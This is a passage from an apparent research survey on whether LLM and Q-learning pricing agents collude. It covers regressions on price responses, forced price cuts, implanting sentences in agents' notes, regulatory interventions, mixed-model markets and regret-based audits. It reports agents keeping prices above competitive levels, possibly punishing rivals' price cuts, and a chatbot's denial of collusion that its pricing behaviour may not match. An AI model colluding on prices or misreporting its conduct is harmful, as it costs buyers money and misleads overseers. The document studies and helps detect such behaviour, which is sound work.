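Here $p_t$ is the agent's price in period $t$, $p'_{t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier, and $e_t$ is whatever the previous prices don't explain. The constant $f$ is different for every firm in every run, so the estimates use only price movements within a run, not differences in price levels between runs. $g$ measures how sticky the agent's own price is, and $r$ measures how strongly it follows its rival. If $r$ is 0.10 and the rival cuts its price by 0.20, the agent cuts its price by 0.02 on average in the next period.

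| | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price ($g$) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Rival's last price ($r$) | 0.103 | 0.022 |
| Standard error of $r$ | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Share of variation explained | 21% | 8% |

The estimates use 2,100 pairs of neighbouring periods per prompt, all from after period 100, when the agents had a full 100-period history. Agents lowered their prices after a rival cut its price and raised them after a rival's increase, and price stickiness spread the reaction over several periods. Fish and colleagues conclude that this is consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and that the strategy is steeper under the profit prompt, which also produced the higher prices.

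The difference between prompts is less certain than it looks in the table. The two values of $r$ differ by 0.081, with a standard error of about 0.048 if the two sets of runs are independent. A gap that large would appear by chance about 9 percent of the time, and the difference in stickiness is no clearer.

### Would this response deter a price cut?

We can use the demand formula to check whether this response would make undercutting unprofitable. Suppose both agents charge the monopoly price of 1.925 and follow the rule estimated for the profit prompt. Agent A cuts its price by 0.263 to 1.662, the most profitable cut, for one period and then returns to 1.925. The cut raises A's profit in that period by 0.074.

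In the next period, agent B lowers its price by 0.103 × 0.263, or about 0.027, to 1.898, which reduces A's profit by 0.014. Roughly half of this reduction in price carries over from each period to the next, so A's losses shrink quickly and add up to 0.026, or 0.023 with a discount factor of 0.95. A therefore still gains about 0.05 overall. For the cut to be unprofitable, $r$ would have to be about 0.30, three times the estimate and well above the top of its 95 percent range, about 0.19.

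Agents with the sales prompt have even less reason to avoid cutting prices. At their average price of 1.69, the best cut gains about 0.016, and the estimated response costs about 0.002.

This calculation assumes that A returns to the old price at once, so it ignores feedback. If A's price recovered only as fast as the regression implies, and both agents kept reacting to each other, B's price would stay low for longer. But A would also keep undercutting B for several more periods, and its total gain would rise to about 0.14, making the cut more attractive.

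A more serious limitation is that the regression fits one straight line to all the observed price changes, many of which were probably small experiments. An agent that ignores small changes but starts a price war after a large one would have a low average response, even though the threat of a price war would still protect the high price. In the extreme case, two agents with grim triggers never cut their prices, so the data contain no punishment to measure. The Q-learning agents that Calvano and colleagues studied responded to almost any price cut by lowering their own prices to about 1.55, and a straight line would describe that reaction badly.

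The estimate can also be positive when nobody is punishing anyone. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* reports that a seller that cares only about its current profit would follow a rival's price cut by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of the cut. GPT-4's average response was much weaker. The estimates imply that its price would eventually fall by only 0.20 per unit even if the rival's cut were permanent. A line fitted to cuts and increases together also can't distinguish an agent that punishes undercutting from one that follows its rival's price up and down.

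The regression is therefore consistent with punishment but does not prove it. The average response, taken at face value, is too weak to deter a price cut. A stronger threat could exist only in reactions the agents rarely or never had to use.

### Planting a sentence in an agent's notes

Fish and colleagues also searched the agents' written plans for fear of punishment. They split the plans from the 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. A program that compares sentences by meaning classified 221 of these as expressing a wish to avoid one, and 60 percent of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. This correlation rests on about a quarter of a percent of the sentences, and an agent might write such a sentence without acting on it.

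To test whether the words affect the price, the researchers used a method they call implantation:

1. They reset a finished run to the start of an early period.
2. They replaced the agent's plans with one sentence about avoiding price wars, and deleted its other notes. One of the sentences, for example, warned against drastic price drops that could set off a price war.
3. They let the agent set its price for that period, and compared it with the price it had set in the original run.

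They did this with three sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs and in each of periods 2 to 13, which gives 3,024 observations. They then repeated it with four sentences about undercutting the competitor, for another 4,032. The table shows the average change in price.

| Planted sentence | All runs | Profit prompt | Sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
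| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

The changes are small, about 9 percent of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Each kind of sentence had more effect on agents whose own notes tended toward the opposite view. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit prompt already tended to avoid price wars, even when they didn't write about price wars.

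The intervention also erased everything else the agent had written, and losing notes can affect pricing. In the single-seller market, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes intact, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased both its plans and its insights after every period. However, both implantation experiments erased the same notes at the same points of the same runs, so the deletion can't explain why prices were 0.077 higher after a sentence about price wars than after one about undercutting. It could explain part of the price change in either experiment, so the data don't show how much the first sentence raised prices and how much the second lowered them. Planting a neutral sentence for comparison would separate these effects from that of the deletion.

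The experiment shows that an agent's written plans help to cause its prices. Researchers usually can't establish this about people, because they can't replace people's thoughts. The experiment is weaker evidence that fear of retaliation causes high prices, because the planted sentences also contain advice about pricing. An agent that reads a plan to avoid drastic price drops may keep its price up just to follow the plan, whatever reason comes with it. Planting the same advice with a different reason, such as that customers distrust sudden discounts, would help to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of fearing retaliation.

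Timing also limits the result. The researchers changed prices in periods 2 to 13, when the agents had little history to use, while the supracompetitive averages come from periods 251 to 300. A sentence that raises one early price might not be the reason prices stay high 250 periods later.

An agent's fear of a price war, even if genuine, is not enough to establish a cartel, because its rival might not respond to undercutting with a price war. If both agents avoid undercutting because they expect a price war that neither would start, their mistaken beliefs about each other are keeping the price high.

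Fish and colleagues also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Agents with the profit prompt wrote relatively more about keeping prices within a profitable range, and agents with the sales prompt wrote more about undercutting. One group concerned ways to reduce production costs, which these agents cannot change, so some of what the plans contain cannot guide prices.

### Price responses under a warning, damages and a new seller

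Garra applied the regression and the text analysis to his 42 runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not the implantation, which would have cost too much. The agents again followed their rivals' prices, but this time the response was weaker with the profit prompt (0.077) than with the sales prompt (0.165), although prices were much higher with the profit prompt. The agents' own prices were much stickier than GPT-4's, with $g$ at 0.92 and 0.83.

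He then tested three interventions, with seven runs per prompt for each:

- The warning added two sentences to the prompt, saying that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties.
- The damages scheme reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed high. In each period, a program estimated the chance of detection, which increased if prices had been well above Nash over the past 25 periods or were rising. It multiplied this chance by a running total of the firm's recent overcharges and subtracted the result from its profit. The agents saw only the reduced profit.
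- The new seller charged a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 in every period. Its presence lowers the Nash price for the two agents to 1.39 and the monopoly price to 1.56.

Garra did not test a fixed fine. He based the damages scheme on Harrington's 2005 model, in which damages reduce the long-run cartel price and a fixed fine leaves it unchanged.

The table compares these runs with the seven baseline runs per prompt in the same currency unit. The response is $r$ for periods 101 to 300.

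| Intervention | Price index, profit prompt | Response, profit prompt | Price index, sales prompt | Response, sales prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.42 |
| Warning | 0.24 | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| Damages | 0.08 | 0.43 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| New seller | −0.37 | 0.02 | −0.57 | 0.14 |

The damages scheme brought prices close to Nash, but this is weak evidence of what had kept them high. If both firms had held the monopoly price, the scheme would eventually have taken about 16 of the 34 that each earned per period, leaving each with less than the 22 it would earn at the Nash price. A seller responding only to its own profits would therefore lower its price, whether or not it had been colluding before.

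The price responses are more informative. With the profit prompt, the agents followed each other most closely under the damages scheme, when prices were barely above the competitive level and the agents had little elevated price to protect. With the sales prompt, they followed each other most closely when there was no intervention, at prices below Nash. Garra warns against reading the response under damages as punishment, and suggests that both agents may have been adjusting together around a lower price.

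His data also show how much the deterrence calculation depends on stickiness. Without any intervention, agents with the profit prompt charged 1.73 on average, and the best one-period cut from that price gains about 0.022. Their response of 0.17 isn't much larger than GPT-4's, but B's price would recover so slowly that A would lose about 0.06 in total at a discount factor of 0.95, so DeepSeek's rule would deter the cut but not GPT-4's. However, Garra notes that his estimates may mostly reflect prices that had already settled. An agent that rarely changes its price has a high $g$ regardless of how it would respond to a large cut.

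The written plans are an equally poor guide. Garra counts 1,610 sentences about price wars without any intervention, 503 with the warning, 670 with damages and 160 with the new seller, and concludes that all three interventions reduced such talk. But the first count appears to cover all 42 baseline runs, while each of the others covers 14. If so, the agents wrote about 38 such sentences per run without intervention, 36 with the warning, 48 with damages and 11 with the new seller. Talk of price wars would then have increased under damages, while prices fell to the competitive level. In the runs with damages, agents with the profit prompt often wrote about maintaining stable coordination at around 1.47, which is the Nash price.

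### Forced price cuts on language models

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* adapts the forced-cut test to agents whose output is random. The researchers copy a running market, including each agent's history and notes, and force one agent to cut its price in one of the copies. Both copies use the same random numbers, so any later difference should come from the cut. To check this, the researchers also made copies without forcing a cut. Models run on the researchers' own servers gave the same answer in 94 to 98 percent of calls, but models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23 to 45 percent. Results for OpenAI's models are therefore noisier, though not biased in either direction.

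The test detects punishment when it occurs. The researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut by charging the Nash price for a period. The model lowered its price by 1.72 for each unit of its rival's cut, and the rival lost money by cutting.

Without such instructions, only one of nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2 in Fish and colleagues' set-up, responded more strongly than a seller that maximises its current profit. It followed a 10 percent cut almost exactly one for one, a much stronger response than the regression estimate for GPT-4. At the monopoly price, matching the cut for a single period would be enough to deter it, because the agent that cuts gains 0.068 and then loses 0.100. In the experiment itself, though, it was unclear whether the cuts made or lost money, and only two of the eight runs looked like a cartel. This is the best evidence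 so far that a current type of model punishes price cuts without being instructed to, but it comes from few runs on a service where identical copies often behave differently.

Most of the other agents seemed to follow simple rules. Qwen3-8B without instructions had a price index of 1.86 and lowered its price by only 0.09 for each unit a rival cut. When the researchers multiplied all money values by ten, its index fell to 0.98, although a change of units should not affect a strategy based on profit.

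The researchers also trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, and in some cases it learned to match the cuts of a rival that kept undercutting it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In the main example of each kind, the pair had a profit gain of 0.96, but the pair trained against the copying rival ignored a forced price cut, while the pair trained against the undercutting rival matched it in full. The matching pair effectively punished only large cuts, since cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. Agents that matched cuts emerged in only four of nine training runs.

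The agents' written reasoning also did not identify which ones punish, since most of those that wrote about price wars never started one. Direct questions are no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude with competitors, it said it would not. Lee and Park found that even an agent that describes its reasoning accurately can have a high profit gain.

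## Changing the rival: coordination or identical models behaving alike

Two sellers that use the same language model and the same prompt may charge the same high price without responding to each other. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) recorded the price each model set in the first period of a simulated market, before it had seen any sales or any rival's price. Google's Gemini charged 3.00 and Anthropic's Claude charged 2.50, each in all 220 cases, and both prices were above the monopoly price of 2.05. Four Gemini sellers that all posted 3.00 in that period could therefore look like a cartel without having reacted to one another.

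*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates this baseline similarity from similarity that agents adjust in response to incentives. Language models showed both in the paper's coordination games. They matched each other extremely well, but were worse than people at staying different when the game rewarded it. These were not pricing games, so the result may not carry over, although undercutting also requires a seller to act differently from a rival running the same model.

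Researchers can separate shared habits from responses by changing who the rival is or what a seller knows about it.

| Change | If the prices come from shared habits | If the sellers respond to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Hide each seller's prices from the other | Prices stay the same | Prices change |
| Compare sellers from different runs | They match as closely as sellers in one run | They match less closely |
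| Give the sellers different models | Each model keeps its usual price | Their prices move together |
| Replace one seller with a stranger | Prices stay the same | Prices may change |

None of these tests shows that a price cut would be unprofitable. A seller that simply copies its rival also responds to it.

### Comparing real pairs with artificial pairs

One of these tests is a proposal that needs no new simulations. Researchers could take seller A from one finished run and seller B from another, and measure the gap between their final prices. These sellers never interacted, so any similarity in their prices can come only from the model, the prompt and the market. If the gap between sellers from the same run is much smaller, something during the run brought their prices closer.

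The numbers below are hypothetical. Both models charge similar high prices, and the two sellers in each run nearly match.

| Run | Model X, seller A | Model X, seller B | Model Y, seller A | Model Y, seller B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 1.85 | 1.80 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1.75 | 1.77 | 1.78 | 1.80 |

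For model X, the average gap is 0.018 within a run and 0.112 across the 20 artificial pairs. The real matching has the smallest total gap of the 120 ways to match the five A sellers with the five B sellers. For model Y, the average gap is 0.016 within a run and 0.010 across artificial pairs, so sharing a model is enough to explain why its sellers' prices match. Those matching prices are therefore not evidence of collusion, but they don't rule it out, because sellers that used the same grim trigger at 1.80 in every run would produce the same table.

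Lee doesn't report this comparison, but the published price ranges allow a rough one. When all four sellers used Claude, they usually settled on the same price to the cent within a run, but that price ranged from 1.75 to 2.25 across runs. Claude's opening price therefore came from the model alone, while its final price depended on how the sellers interacted.

### Unequal patience, data and size

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan changed one seller at a time in the standard duopoly. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. Each prompt included the agent's discount factor, which was 0.95 for "patient" agents and 0 for "myopic" ones, but not the demand formula. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. They ran each pairing ten times.

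| Sellers | Average price | Above Nash | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | 1.472 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 |
| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | 1.775 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learning agent | 1.506 | 2% | 0.07 |
| Patient agent and Q-learning agent still learning | 1.583 | 8% | 0.24 |

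The Q-learning pairs never met the convergence condition, so their rows show the lower of the two prices in the final period, averaged over runs. These rows aren't directly comparable with the others.

To check the model's competence, the researchers first gave it the demand formula for a different one-shot market and counted a price as correct if it was within 5 percent of the theoretical value. In 50 trials, the two competing sellers were correct 46 and 42 times, and a monopolist with two products was correct 48 times for each product. This test is much easier than it looks. With the values they used (quality 4, cost 3, differentiation 0.1 and outside option 1), the Nash price is 3.12 and the monopoly price is 3.15. Both prices would count as correct for the competing sellers and for the monopolist, and so would 3.00, the seller's cost.

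In another check, a single seller that couldn't see the formula settled at 1.82 by period 224, within about 1 percent of its monopoly price. The two myopic agents are a better test because they found the Nash price from sales data with a rival present. Their result also shows that two copies of this model don't automatically charge high prices in this market.

**Unequal patience.** In the run the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the myopic one about 1.60. The myopic agent had a discount factor of zero, so the threat of future punishment can't explain its price. By the demand formula, its best single-period price was 1.55, which would have earned it only 1 percent more. Prices stayed above Nash because the patient agent kept its price up, although it could have earned about 5 percent more per period by cutting it. But the patient agent did react to its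 rival, since patient agents charged about 1.80 when they faced each other.

**Unequal data.** Keppo and colleagues also work out how hidden prices should affect a grim trigger. If the rival notices a price cut with probability $\rho$, cutting is unprofitable when

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{\pi^D-\pi^M+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

With the profits of the standard duopoly, the minimum discount factor that sustains collusion rises from 0.39 when the rival notices every price cut to 0.87 when it notices one in ten. At a discount factor of 0.95, a detection chance of about 3.4 percent would be enough to sustain collusion. A seller that can't see prices could use its own lost sales to detect a large cut far more often than that, so the model gives little reason to expect prices to fall as far as they did.

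The example run suggests a simpler explanation. The agent without price data chose 1.60 early and stayed there. Its rival tried lower prices and settled at 1.55, which earns within 0.2 percent of the best single-period profit against 1.60. The first agent could have earned about 3 percent more by charging 1.51. One seller hadn't found its best price and the other nearly had, which explains these prices without any threat. The remaining excess over Nash in that run looks more like spurious collusion than a weakened cartel.

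The researchers hid prices from only one seller. Hiding them from both would be a cleaner test. If the two agents still charged 1.80, they could not be responding to each other's posted prices, though each might still react to its own sales.

**Different sizes.** Pairing a large agent with the 14-billion-parameter agent barely changed the final price, although the pair took 458 periods on average to meet the convergence condition, compared with 195 for two large agents. Both models belong to the same family and are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained to imitate its outputs. They differ more in size than in what they learned, so this pairing is a weak test of whether high prices depend on shared training.

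**Q-learning rivals.** Keppo and colleagues conclude that Q-learning agents cannot interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. The Q-learning agents may also have been poorly trained. At the reported rate of experimentation, an agent would make only about 250 random price choices in training, compared with about 250,000 at the rate Eschenbaum and colleagues used. The agents had also trained against a different partner. A different kind of rival doesn't always bring prices down. In Bichler and colleagues' study, language-model agents earned high profits against standard learning algorithms and kept simple undercutting programs' prices up by setting a high price for them to follow.

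**More sellers.** The researchers report prices 36 percent above Nash with three patient agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five, but they measure all three against the two-seller Nash price. With the correct benchmark for each number of sellers, the figures are 46, 23 and 15 percent. The 15 percent figure is based on the lowest price in the market, so competition among five sellers was weaker than the reported 3 percent suggests.

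### Do matching high prices identify collusion?

Keppo and colleagues argue that price convergence and prices above Nash together distinguish genuine collusion from competitive convergence. This test rules out sellers that converge on the Nash price, but not sellers that merely behave alike. Two programs that always charged 1.80 and ignored each other would pass it after 100 periods.

The convergence condition is easy to meet, as their own results show. The average price of the patient pairs had a standard deviation of only 0.027 over the ten runs. If that measures the spread between runs, two runs chosen at random would differ by about 0.03, well within the 5 percent margin of 0.09. Agents from different runs would therefore usually count as converging even though they had never interacted.

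The price level is also ambiguous. A seller with no competitor would charge 1.80 in this market, almost exactly what the patient pairs charged. Two agents each pricing as if it had no competitor would therefore look the same as the pairs that Keppo and colleagues describe as colluding. Patient agents charged less against myopic ones, which is evidence against this explanation, but the convergence condition is not evidence against it.

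The researchers repeated some pairings with GPT-5-mini, running each five times. The next table adds the profit gain that two firms would have if both charged the average price.

| GPT-5-mini sellers | Average price | Above Nash | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.312 | 57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.999 | 36% | 0.96 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 2.087 | 42% | 0.83 |

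Two patient agents charged far more than the monopoly price, and each would have earned about 40 percent more if both had lowered their prices to that level. The mixed pairs, whose lower prices Keppo and colleagues read as weaker collusion, came closer to what a cartel would want. Ranking the pairs by percentage above Nash reverses their ranking by profit, which is a more serious version of the comparison problem described earlier.

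Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost, which would earn each about a tenth of the Nash profit. This model therefore fails the test that the DeepSeek agents passed. When the prompt told two patient agents to avoid collusion, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04. If they had only stopped colluding, they should have charged about 1.47. Both copies seem to have overreacted to the same instruction, which is another way a shared model can produce matching prices.

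### Mixing four models

Lee tested shared models more directly, using four firms in a market otherwise like the standard duopoly. The firms were run by inexpensive versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Each model received the same short prompt, the last 20 periods of market history and its own brief notes. Lee tested all 11 combinations in which the four sellers used the same model, were split evenly between two models, or each used a different model. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods.

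The results cover the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of them. The third column shows the average profit gain from the single-model markets of the models in the mix.

| Market | Profit gain | Expected from single-model markets | Average price | Settled runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | | 2.29 | 19 |
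| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The market with Gemini and Claude had the highest profit gain of all, so sellers don't need to share a model to reach nearly full monopoly profit. The two models opened at 3.00 and 2.50, but in 14 of the 20 runs they ended with nearly equal profits, usually because they had settled on the same price, which shared habits can't explain.

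However, the models' responses look more like following than punishment. In periods 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude cut their prices about half the time when a rival newly undercut them. After period 30, Gemini did so 22 percent of the time and Claude 18 percent. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a much larger share of the profit, and Gemini mostly let this continue. According to Lee, Gemini raises prices because it starts high and stops adjusting while prices are still high, and its rivals then profit by charging slightly less.

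As with GPT-4's price responses, these figures come from ordinary play, so they don't rule out a harsher response to a large price cut.

GPT's runs show that sellers can respond to each other without coordinating on a profitable price. Its notes mostly contained a rule to stay close to rivals' prices, with no calculation of profit. In 14 of 20 all-GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. Because these sellers followed each other, they could pass an artificial-pair test, although they earned less than competing firms would.

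Shared habits explain the worst all-Gemini runs better than coordination does. In four of the 20 runs, all sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the Nash profit. Under the demand formula, any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much by cutting its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

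The evidence on mixing models in general is less clear. Mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model had a much lower profit gain than the single-model average, but it also contained GPT, which kept most markets from settling. Lee did not test a market with the other three models and a second copy of one of them, so the effect of having more models can't be separated from the effect of including GPT. Without GPT, the two-model markets averaged 0.66 and the single-model markets 0.58.

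None of the seven mixing effects in Lee's main test remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between two batches of ten runs. The claim that Gemini raises prices in mixed markets is therefore plausible but tentative.

### Facing a stranger

Eschenbaum and colleagues replaced the rival after training. They trained many pairs of Q-learning agents with the same settings but different random numbers, took one agent from each of two pairs, froze what they had learned and let them set prices against each other. The average profit gain was 0.70 to 0.87 in training, depending on the sellers' costs. Against a stranger with the same costs it fell to about zero, and more periods of play didn't restore it. (An average of zero doesn't prove that the strangers charged the Nash price.)

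This is good evidence that shared habits don't explain the high prices in training. The strangers had the same algorithm and settings as the original partners, so if those were enough to produce high prices, the new pairs should have charged high prices too.

Each agent had instead learned a rule that worked with its own partner. Even pairs that had settled on the same high price reacted very differently to a forced cut. In one example, the researchers combined agents from two such pairs and traced where their prices would go from every possible starting point. The new pair's prices could settle in several places, but not at the old high price.

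Agents that fail to cooperate with a new rival may therefore still have been colluding with their original one. Members of two human cartels with different rules for starting and ending price wars might also fail to cooperate if they were paired. The result matters more for firms that train their software privately, because a program that colludes with its training partner may compete with the rival it meets in the market. When the agents kept learning, high profits eventually returned, but the researchers judge that this would take too long in a real market. The original training had taken more than two million periods on average.

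They also trained agents that could see only their own last price. In markets with higher costs, these agents reached high profits and kept them against rivals they hadn't trained with. Once its learning is frozen, such an agent can't react to its rival, so it can't punish a price cut. A high price that persists after a change of rival may therefore be a fixed pricing pattern that an undercutting seller could exploit.

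For LLM pricing agents, researchers could pause two runs and swap the rivals, letting each seller keep its notes and price history. A seller that charged 1.80 before the swap and was still charging it long afterward, whatever the new rival charged, would be following a habit.

### Does the cause matter if buyers pay the same?

Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm buyers however they arise, and that authorities judge human firms by their conduct, not their thoughts. The first point is right. Lee measured buyers' gains from trade on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the Nash outcome. The all-Gemini markets scored −0.19 and the all-GPT markets −0.11, so buyers were worse off than under a cartel, even though the GPT sellers earned less than they would under competition. An authority that looked only for successful cartels would miss this harm.

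The cause of the high prices still matters because it affects what would end them. Calvano and colleagues argued that an owner has reason to replace a program that misprices, but not one that keeps prices high to avoid a rival's punishment. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage competing firms to use different algorithms, but this could backfire if the high prices don't depend on a shared model. For example, Gemini and Claude earned more in a market together than either did in a market where every firm used the same model.

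Researchers can investigate the cause without access to a model's internal reasoning, because they can observe how a seller responds to a price cut. They have now forced such cuts on language models.

Shared software could itself result from an agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) treat choosing a learning program's settings as a game between designers. They gave each of two designers 1,000 possible settings for a Q-learning agent and simulated every combination in a market with identical products. They found only one combination from which neither designer could gain by changing settings alone, and its prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that steady high prices require the designers to choose settings together, and they regard this as explicit collusion.

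Their result depends on counting the profits lost while the agents learn, and it covers one simple kind of algorithm. It is harder to apply to language models, which firms may choose for reasons unrelated to pricing. Two shops that subscribe to the same model because it is cheap and reliable have not agreed on anything, even if the model leads both to charge the same high price.

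## Tests on one seller alone: regret and exploitability

Forcing a price cut or swapping a rival requires control of at least two sellers, which researchers have in a simulation but a competition authority doesn't have in a real market. The authority could instead take one seller's records and check whether its prices look like a competent attempt to make money, given what its rivals charged. A competing seller should pass this test whatever its rivals do, while a cartel member should fail because it keeps passing up the chance to undercut them.

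### Regret

Regret is the extra profit a seller would have made with the best alternative price, holding rivals' actual prices fixed. If the seller charged $p_t$ in period $t$ and its rival charged $p'_t$, average regret over $T$ periods is

$$R=\max_{p}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi(p,p'_t)-\pi(p_t,p'_t)\right]$$

Computer scientists call an algorithm "no-regret" if this average shrinks to zero over time, whatever the rivals do. Bichler and colleagues note that several standard learning algorithms have this property, including exponential weights.

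The table applies the formula to the standard duopoly when both firms always charge the same price.

| Price of both firms | Profit of each | Best alternative price | Profit at that price | Regret | Regret as share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (cost) | 0 | 1.32 | 0.069 | 0.069 | – |
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.55 | 0.254 | 1.51 | 0.256 | 0.002 | 1% |
| 1.70 | 0.304 | 1.57 | 0.321 | 0.017 | 6% |
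| 1.80 | 0.327 | 1.61 | 0.364 | 0.037 | 11% |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1.662 | 0.412 | 0.074 | 22% |
| 2.10 | 0.315 | 1.72 | 0.466 | 0.151 | 48% |

At the monopoly price, each firm could have earned 22 percent more by undercutting. If its rival uses a grim trigger, a cut would start a price war, so the firm has a good reason not to undercut. But the regret formula takes the rival's price as given, so it leaves out the price war. A firm that makes the right decision for a cartel member therefore has high regret, which makes the measure useful.

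An incompetent seller also has high regret. At a shared price of 1.80, regret is 0.037 whether the firms fear retaliation for cutting prices or have failed to learn that a lower price earns more. Two firms that sell at cost have almost as much regret as two firms in a perfect cartel, even though their prices don't harm buyers. The all-Gemini markets that stayed at 3.00 would fail a regret test by a wide margin, although nothing in Lee's results suggests that those sellers were enforcing the price.

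Mild collusion is hard to detect from a seller's regret. If two firms hold a price of 1.55, each gives up less than 1 percent of its profit by not undercutting.

### Comparing each price with its own replacement

The formula above compares everything the seller did with one fixed price. A stricter version, called calibrated regret or swap regret, takes each price the seller used and finds the best replacement for it in the periods when the seller charged it:

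$$R_{cal}=\sum_{p}\max_{q}\frac1T\sum_{t:\,p_t=p}\left[\pi(q,p'_t)-\pi(p,p'_t)\right]$$

An example in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) shows why the difference matters. Two firms have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the one that gives the larger surplus, or neither if both cost more than they are worth to the buyer. The firms would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, and about 0.60 and 0.66 if they colluded.

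Suppose firm 2 always charges 0.66. Firm 1 can tell which buyers value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It therefore never undercuts firm 2 on the buyers they could compete for. Firm 1 earns 0.178 per buyer, while the best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177. Firm 1 has no regret by the first formula because its private information is worth slightly more than the profit it gives up by not competing.

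Calibrated regret treats the 0.66 price separately. Replacing 0.66 with 0.60 whenever firm 1 charged it would have raised the firm's profit by 0.013 per buyer, and replacing it with 0.52 would have raised profit by 0.019 per buyer, or 11 percent.

The stricter version also allows for innocent reasons why prices move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher then. Their prices are correlated, but each hotel may still be charging its best price each day.

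Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that the weaker version can fail even when no firm has private information. In their example, one seller uses a mean-based algorithm. Bichler and colleagues proved that such algorithms reach or nearly reach the Nash price when every seller uses one. Here, the other seller deliberately leads the algorithm to high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, and regret by the first formula vanishes for both. Two sellers cannot both earn this much if calibrated regret vanishes for both.

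### An audit based on one seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang base an audit on calibrated regret. They define a seller as non-collusive if it approximately best responds to the market it faces. They acknowledge that a seller might fail this standard without colluding, but they think the requirement is fair because good algorithms already meet it.

For each period, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each price on the list. It doesn't need the source code, the demand formula or even the rivals' prices. To estimate what another price would have sold, the auditor divides the sales at each price by the probability of charging it, as Exp3 does. This works only if the program tries every price at least occasionally. If it doesn't, the seller can add random prices, but these reduce its profit somewhat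 and so raise the regret that the auditor measures.

The auditor also doesn't know the seller's cost, so it considers a range of plausible costs and uses the one that gives the lowest regret. A seller that passes is therefore "plausibly" non-collusive, meaning that its prices would be competitive under at least one plausible cost.

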